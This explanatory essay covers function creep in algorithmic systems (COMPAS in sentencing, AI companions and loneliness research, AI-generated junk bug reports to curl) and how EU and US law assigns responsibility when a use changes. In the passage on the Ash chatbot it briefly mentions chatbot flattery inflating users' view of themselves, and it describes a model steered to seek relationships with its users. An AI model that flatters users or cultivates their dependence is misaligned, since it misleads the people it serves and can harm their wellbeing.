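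The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), let the sentence stand because the judge had other grounds for it and said he would have imposed it without the COMPAS scores. But the court ruled that judges may consider the scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions to attach to probation, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

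The court also required every sentencing report that includes the scores to carry a written warning to judges. It must state that COMPAS was made for corrections staff, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. It must also state that the company keeps its formula secret and that studies have raised questions about racial bias.

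The court called COMPAS "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because a sentence has several purposes and the scores are relevant to only some of them. One purpose is retribution, which depends on what somebody has already done. A judge could not use a score to work out how much punishment a past crime deserves, even if the score predicted every future crime perfectly.

A California judge made the same point in *Machine Bias*, an article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The judge said that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he has a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk. The judge thought such factors were more useful for choosing probation conditions than for deciding who should go to prison.

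Some evidence supported using COMPAS for its original purpose. New York tested it on more than 16,000 people on probation and found it 71% accurate. That result is relevant to supervising people on probation in New York, but it can't show that a Wisconsin judge who reads the score will choose a better sentence.

In another Wisconsin case, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who co-created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS, which suggests the scores had added about six months.

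Judges rarely say this so plainly, and one case doesn't show how often it happens. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis using Wisconsin data, found that people's risk levels may not correspond to the length of their sentences, which suggests that judges often depart from the risk levels.

### How function creep happens

COMPAS reached the courtroom in small steps. Officials attached a report meant for caseworkers to the file that judges read, prosecutors began to quote it, and some judges gave it weight. Brennan testified that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions are made there.

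Function creep is the usual name for a system spreading beyond its original purpose in this way. In *The Concept of Function Creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) asks why people call some expansions function creep and others innovation. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like more of the same, but at some point the activity has become a different one without people having had a chance to argue about it. COMPAS reached that point when a score meant for planning someone's treatment became a reason to imprison them.

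By this definition, using AlphaFold's score to find disordered proteins was not function creep, because its developers announced the new use and published the comparison. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because being easy to repurpose is one of their core features. If so, providers should expect function creep in their own systems.

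The provider may also come to welcome the new use. After the Loomis ruling, the COMPAS vendor, by then called equivant, published *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* and wrote in its subtitle that the court "affirms" the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limits. Under the EU's definition, promotional material like this would help make sentencing part of a product's intended purpose.

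### Confiding in ELIZA

A system can also start causing harm without changing, because people now want something else from it. Chatbots tend to be patient, agreeable and always available. These qualities are good in a tool for editing letters but may be less good in somebody's main confidant.

People began confiding in chatbots almost as soon as chatbots existed. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and did not set out to invent a chatbot. In his own paper, Weizenbaum describes its method as text manipulation. The program finds a keyword, splits the sentence around it and reassembles the pieces by a fixed rule. When a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA returned her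 words with "my" changed to "your" and "me" to "you". Its best-known script imitated a therapist who encourages patients to keep talking.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew that it was only a program. In his account, quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024) in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, she tried it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Psychiatrists around Boston urged him to develop ELIZA for their patients, although colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious.

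"Delusion" seems too strong a word for the secretary's request for privacy, since someone may want to keep a diary private without believing that it understands her. The story does show that people will tell personal things to a program that does very little. But neither Weizenbaum's surprise nor the psychiatrists' enthusiasm was evidence about whether talking to ELIZA helped anyone.

### Are AI companions making people lonely?

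Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

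Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. An invented example shows how the first explanation could produce the whole pattern. In a group of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely, and using AI makes nobody lonelier. Half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others try an AI companion, which makes 150 + 175 = 325 users, close to Gallup's 33%. Among the users, 46% are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

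Users also describe benefits. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the young people surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. In online discussions analysed in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users describe a safe place to vent and help with organising their thoughts, but also dependence. Research reviewed in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) found that other users value the chance to rehearse social situations, but also that some kinds of distressed language increased among companion users.

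These accounts are good evidence of why people come back, but weaker evidence of how their lives have changed. To measure that, researchers need to follow people over time and, preferably, randomly assign what each person gets.

### What the experiments found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial, run by OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 adults were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

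On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because everybody used the chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who had started at the same level but used it less. However, participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

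Random assignment should give firmer answers about voice and topic. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open conversation did. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent chatting, which was itself affected by the version people received. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16. People who spent six minutes on text may therefore differ from those who spent six minutes on voice, and the adjustment partly undoes the random assignment.

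Shorter experiments tend to find that AI companions relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after every daily session for a week. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, although loneliness fell in that group too. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another study it describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer helped more than texting with an AI, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

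The relief may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model to seek a relationship with its users. It lifted their mood at first, but the effect faded with repetition. After a month, the researchers found no discernible effect on emotional health (estimate 0.00 standard deviations, range −0.05 to 0.05). This range makes a large average benefit or harm from this design unlikely, though a few people could still have been badly affected.

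Evidence on longer use is less reassuring and less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. Harm could plausibly occur this way, but a prediction does not establish a cause. The current evidence best supports the view that chatbots often make people feel better for a while, and that heavy use is a reason to look more closely at how somebody is doing.

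Developers have mostly aimed at the short-term effect. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), an audit of research on emotional-support systems, classified the goals of 60 papers that presented a system. Of these, 57 aimed only at relief and three aimed to build the user's ability to cope. The audit also checked 91 records for long-term follow-up and found none. A system trained to provide relief could achieve that goal while its users gradually stopped phoning their friends.

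### A chatbot built for therapy

By contrast, Therabot's developers at Dartmouth College worked with experts to fine-tune a language model for treating mental illness, then tested it for that purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

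*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). A waiting list is an easy comparison, though, because people on it receive no attention and know it. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much the special training added.

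Therabot's success does not carry over to general chatbots. Its developers point out that nobody has trained or evaluated companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. Patients also choose to use a therapy app, whereas someone using a general chatbot may start with a cover letter and end up describing thoughts of suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, notes that little research has examined this kind of use.

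Evaluations also need to test for harm. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of another mental health chatbot, Ash, through their first four weeks. They point out that earlier evaluations rarely monitored possible harms such as an inflated view of oneself. This is sensible to check in a chatbot, because flattery readily persuades people that they were in the right. Their study compared users only with their earlier selves, so it can't separate the effect of Ash from the recovery many people make anyway.

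### When other people bear the cost

The judge who sentenced Paul Zilly used COMPAS, and Zilly, who had neither provided nor used it, served the time. A more recent case involves people who never agreed to have anything to do with a chatbot.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data, used to pay rewards for reports of security faults. Chatbots let people produce a convincing report in minutes without understanding the code. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. In earlier years, more than 15% had. A report typically took three or four members of the security team half an hour each, and sometimes much longer.

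If three people each spend half an hour on a false report, it takes 1.5 hours of the team's time. When 15% of reports are real, the team reads about 5.7 false ones for each real one, which takes 8.5 hours. At 5%, it reads 19, which takes 28.5 hours. People wrote some of those false reports without AI, so AI is not responsible for the whole increase. Those who used a chatbot got a polished document and a chance of a reward for almost no effort, so they had little reason to give it a thumbs-down. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

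In autumn 2025 a researcher used AI tools to find problems in curl's code, and the maintainers made dozens of fixes as a result, so the use of AI was not itself the trouble. In this case, somebody competent had checked the findings before sending them, so the person who stood to gain did the work of checking.

### Warning signs

Each kind of harm leaves different traces, and a provider will find only some of them in its own logs:

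| Possible problem | Signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven accuracy | Customers cite an output in decisions that the instructions exclude, or ask to connect it to a new process | Compare outputs with known answers to the new question |
| A tendency that has become harmful | A small group's use keeps growing, its conversations move from tasks to distress, or people say they can't manage without the system | Ask a random sample about their contact with other people, now and in three months |
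| Costs to outsiders | People without accounts complain, or organisations ban or limit AI-written submissions | Ask recipients how long each item took them and whether it was correct |

Averages can hide the second problem, so the provider should look at the heaviest users separately. If 95 people use a chatbot for 4 minutes a day and 5 people use it for 30 minutes, the average is 5.3 minutes, almost the same as in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

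It can also find out whether heavy use is a cause of loneliness or only a symptom. Suppose it shows a random half of its heavy users a daily suggestion to take a break. After three months, that half uses the chatbot for 35 minutes a day instead of 40, and scores 2.45 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.50 for the others. The estimated effect of use is:

*difference in loneliness ÷ difference in use = 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 points per daily minute*

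This assumes that the suggestion affects loneliness only by reducing use. The experiment also has to be large. If scores vary as much as they did at the start of the OpenAI and MIT trial, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.09 between groups of 500 people, but only about 0.02 between groups of 10,000.

### Blocking, discouraging or adopting a use

A provider that finds a harmful or doubtful use can block it, discourage it, or adopt it as an intended purpose and test the system for it. Blocking makes most sense when mistakes are serious and no test could show that the system is fit for the job. Using COMPAS to set the length of a prison term is one such case, because no data record how much punishment a person deserves. This use was also easy to block, since Wisconsin only had to leave the scores out of its sentencing reports, as it did while Loomis's appeal was pending.

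Warning people against a use is easier than changing the product, but it is likely to work less well because people can ignore the warning. Loomis's report carried one, and the prosecutor cited the scores anyway. A chatbot could instead require a working demonstration of a security fault before helping to write the report, which would have saved curl's volunteers many hours. A provider worried about dependence could make its chatbot's voice less expressive, since trial participants talked longest to the expressive one. The provider would need to check the result, because in the same trial heavy use of the *neutral* voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than heavy use of text.

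Emotional support is the hardest use to decide on. A provider that blocks it has to consider what its users would do instead. Some would call a friend or see a doctor, but a person who already feels like a burden might tell nobody. Losing a companion that someone has relied on for months may also hurt, and *Disrupted Companionship* suggests the effects will vary with the relationship and how the provider ends it. When a use is already common and the alternatives are poor, adopting it is usually more responsible than blocking it, provided the provider does the work that adoption involves.

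If people use a general chatbot for emotional support, its provider should state whom the support is for and which conditions it does not treat, and test the chatbot on conversations that mix a practical request with distress. The provider should also compare it with what people would otherwise have, including a phone call to a friend, and measure users' mood after a chat and their contact with other people after several months. Until those results are in, the provider can still let the chatbot offer a sympathetic answer and help finding a person to talk to, but should not advertise it as a companion or a therapist.

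## Deciding who is responsible when the use changes

Eric Loomis's sentencing involved the company that made COMPAS, the officials who put its scores in the file, the prosecutor who cited them and the judge who read them. Product laws try to assign duties among such parties before anything goes wrong. Many assign them according to the product's purpose, so a change of purpose can move duties from one party to another.

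### How the EU's AI Act assigns duties

The AI Act sorts systems largely by what their providers intend them for. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants or assessing credit, has to test, document and monitor it, while the provider of a tool for summarising meetings has few duties. Most of a provider's duties therefore depend on the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12), which relies on the provider's own documents and sales material.

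A provider might try to avoid responsibility by describing its product narrowly. The EU AI Act limits this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. Under Article 3(13), such misuse can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If teachers will predictably use an exam-marking tool to accuse pupils of cheating, its provider has to consider that. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it does not apply to the maker of a general assistant that says its product is not for hiring, however many recruiters use it.

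The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways for a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

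The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. A change of purpose can have this effect even if the code stays the same, but only if the new purpose is high-risk. Turning a general assistant into a companion for lonely customers changes its purpose just as much, but Article 25 would not normally apply because companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

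### Models without a single purpose

A law that assigns duties by purpose is hard to apply to a model that can write a poem, explain a lease and rank job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine. If duties began only when somebody chose a high-risk purpose, the model's developer might have none, and the company that chose the purpose would have to document a model it had not built.

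The legislators therefore created separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Whatever people use the model for, its developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that one company may provide the model and another the system built on it, in which case both have duties.

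A company that modifies a model can also become its provider if the modification takes enough computing power. The Act does not deal with this question, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the Commission set a threshold in guidance of more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that fine-tuned the model on its old job applications would use a minute fraction of this and would not become the provider of the *model*, though it could become the provider of a high-risk *system* by rewriting one paragraph of instructions.

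### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left many others in place:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since August 2025, with longer for models already on the market |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
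| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI. Previously, they had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority.

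The amendment also made Article 25 more specific about what an original provider must do for a company that takes over its role. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

### A general assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys a general assistant from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. Staff use it to draft letters and find documents. The personnel department then gives the assistant a standing instruction to score every job application from 0 to 100, and recruiters interview the 20 people with the highest scores.

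The Act treats filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as converting applications to one format, but it does not exempt profiling people, which would include scoring them on their work history. The retailer has therefore changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a screening tool.

| Party | Before the change | After it, once the high-risk duties apply |
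|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model and informs companies that build on it | The same, plus a written agreement on the information and access the retailer needs |
| Software firm | Meets the transparency duties for its assistant | The same for other customers. It also helps the retailer to comply, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses |
| Retailer | Supports its staff's understanding of AI | Manages risks, checks data and accuracy, keeps documents and logs, registers the tool and monitors it. As deployer, it also assigns trained people to oversee the tool and tells applicants about it |
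| Recruiter | Follows the retailer's instructions | The same, since the Act's duties fall on the retailer |

Much of the retailer's new work consists of steps the personnel office skipped when it ranked applicants with a spam filter, such as testing whether the scores are related to ability.

Responsibility is less clear if one recruiter pastes a dozen CVs into the assistant without being told to. The law defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, and the recruiter has not changed those. A standing instruction from the personnel department to use the assistant this way looks much more like a new statement of purpose.

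If the retailer makes the change in December 2026, it has about a year before a provider's duties under the AI Act apply. The Act's transitional rules may exempt a tool already in service when those duties begin, until its design changes significantly. Rejected applicants can already rely on European discrimination law, which covers hiring, and data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

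### Health advice and the American test

American law on medical devices also starts from purpose, but evidence of that purpose isn't limited to the seller's documents. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, though the law excludes some functions, such as encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show this intent.

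A seller's knowledge of how people use a product can also be evidence of intent. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* reproduces the wording for drugs, which says that knowingly offering a product for a use the seller does not advertise may show intent. In 2021, the FDA added that it will not infer a new intended use of an approved drug or legally marketed device "solely" from the firm's knowledge that health care providers use it that way (Ropes & Gray, 2021).

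That limit does not obviously protect a general chatbot, which is not an approved device and gets most of its health questions from people who are not doctors. A company whose logs contain millions of such questions could have to account for that use under the text of the rule.

In practice, the FDA has left general chatbots alone. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

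A test based on purpose gives companies a reason not to claim a medical purpose. A company that builds a chatbot to treat depression, and says so, is selling a medical device, while a company whose general chatbot discusses depression with far more people may not be. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. This argument is more convincing for a product with "Health" in its name than for an ordinary chatbot, because the name and design are evidence of intent. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, however, argues that costly rules would keep even purpose-built mental health chatbots from people who need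 simple help. Regulating only those chatbots would burden companies that consulted experts and leave general chatbots untouched, which is also a reason to examine the general ones.

The FDA set out its latest position on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper that asks for feedback on rating a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper considers chats that begin with general information and gradually move to telling the patient what to do. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share that monitoring.

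The FDA says its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and does not change policy. Comments closed on 19 October. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop its policy. The proposed risk scale would reflect what a system does in conversation more closely than a label can, but would apply only to products that already count as devices.

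### The Los Angeles verdict

Companies can also be liable when people use a product much as its designers expected. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and testified that she later developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

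In American law, Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by focusing on the apps' design. They argued that endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps irresistible to children. Their complaint was therefore about how the companies had pursued engagement.

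The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was 30%, or $1.8 million.

Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. At trial, the companies pointed to records of abuse at home and said that Kaley's therapist had never documented social media as a factor. The jury did not have to find that the apps were the only cause. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in his testimony that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. This is the retention argument for engagement, which is weakest when users return out of compulsion.

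The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube did the same on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

A second Los Angeles trial, over claims brought by two teenagers (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), ended without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube settled, Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, and Snap's settlement became public on 2 November. The March verdict came in a test case for about 2,000 others, but it does not bind their juries, and an appeal court could still overturn it.

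### Provider, deployer or user?

The argument for holding the provider responsible is strongest when the objective is at fault, because the provider chose it and can change it for every customer. The provider can also see patterns across customers that no single customer would notice. Suppose 200 employers use the same assistant to screen applicants, and it marks people down for career breaks. Fixing this might cost the provider €300,000, whereas working around it might cost each employer €10,000, or €2 million in total.

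Without an employer's records, the provider can't tell whether high scores predict good work in that employer's warehouse. A provider held responsible for every possible use might also block many useful ones.

The deployer chooses where the model is used. The retailer decided that applicants with low scores wouldn't get an interview, it benefits from the quicker selection, and it can compare the scores with the judgement of experienced recruiters. But it can't retrain the model and may not be able to find out why a score is low.

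The argument for holding users responsible is that they choose the aim. It is strongest when the user understands the risk and someone else bears the harm, as when a person sends curl's volunteers an unchecked security report in the hope of a reward. It is much weaker when the user can't judge the output, as with a patient asking about symptoms, and it hardly applies to a six-year-old watching YouTube.

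These arguments support giving each duty to whoever can reasonably carry it out, so several parties may share responsibility for one harm. The Los Angeles jury divided the damages between two companies. Article 25 instead transfers the whole role of provider. This gives regulators one company to hold to account, but that company may be responsible for technology it can't examine. The original provider's duty to cooperate is meant to prevent this.

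When several parties share responsibility, each can assume that another is checking. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Specifying in a contract who will run each check, and how often, would reduce confusion.

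### What usage policies can shift

A provider's usage policy is evidence of the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a provider that clearly states that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one has no duty to cooperate and hand over documentation. If the software firm's policy said this, the retailer would have a provider's duties without the information it needed to meet them, and would do better to buy a tool made for hiring. A contract can also settle which company pays if a claim succeeds.

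But a rejected applicant has not signed that contract, so it can't take away the applicant's rights. A ban in the small print also won't count for much if the firm's advertisements show a recruiter sorting CVs with the assistant. The American test also covers design and distribution. Meta's rules required Instagram users to be at least 13, but Kaley's lawyers showed the jury an internal memo about how often 11-year-olds came back to the app.

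A written ban can count against a provider, because it shows the provider foresaw the use. If the provider's logs record thousands of customers ignoring the ban and the provider does nothing, the ban is poor evidence of what the provider intends. A provider that wants to enforce the ban could have the assistant decline to score applicants, and offer employers a separate version that it has tested for hiring.
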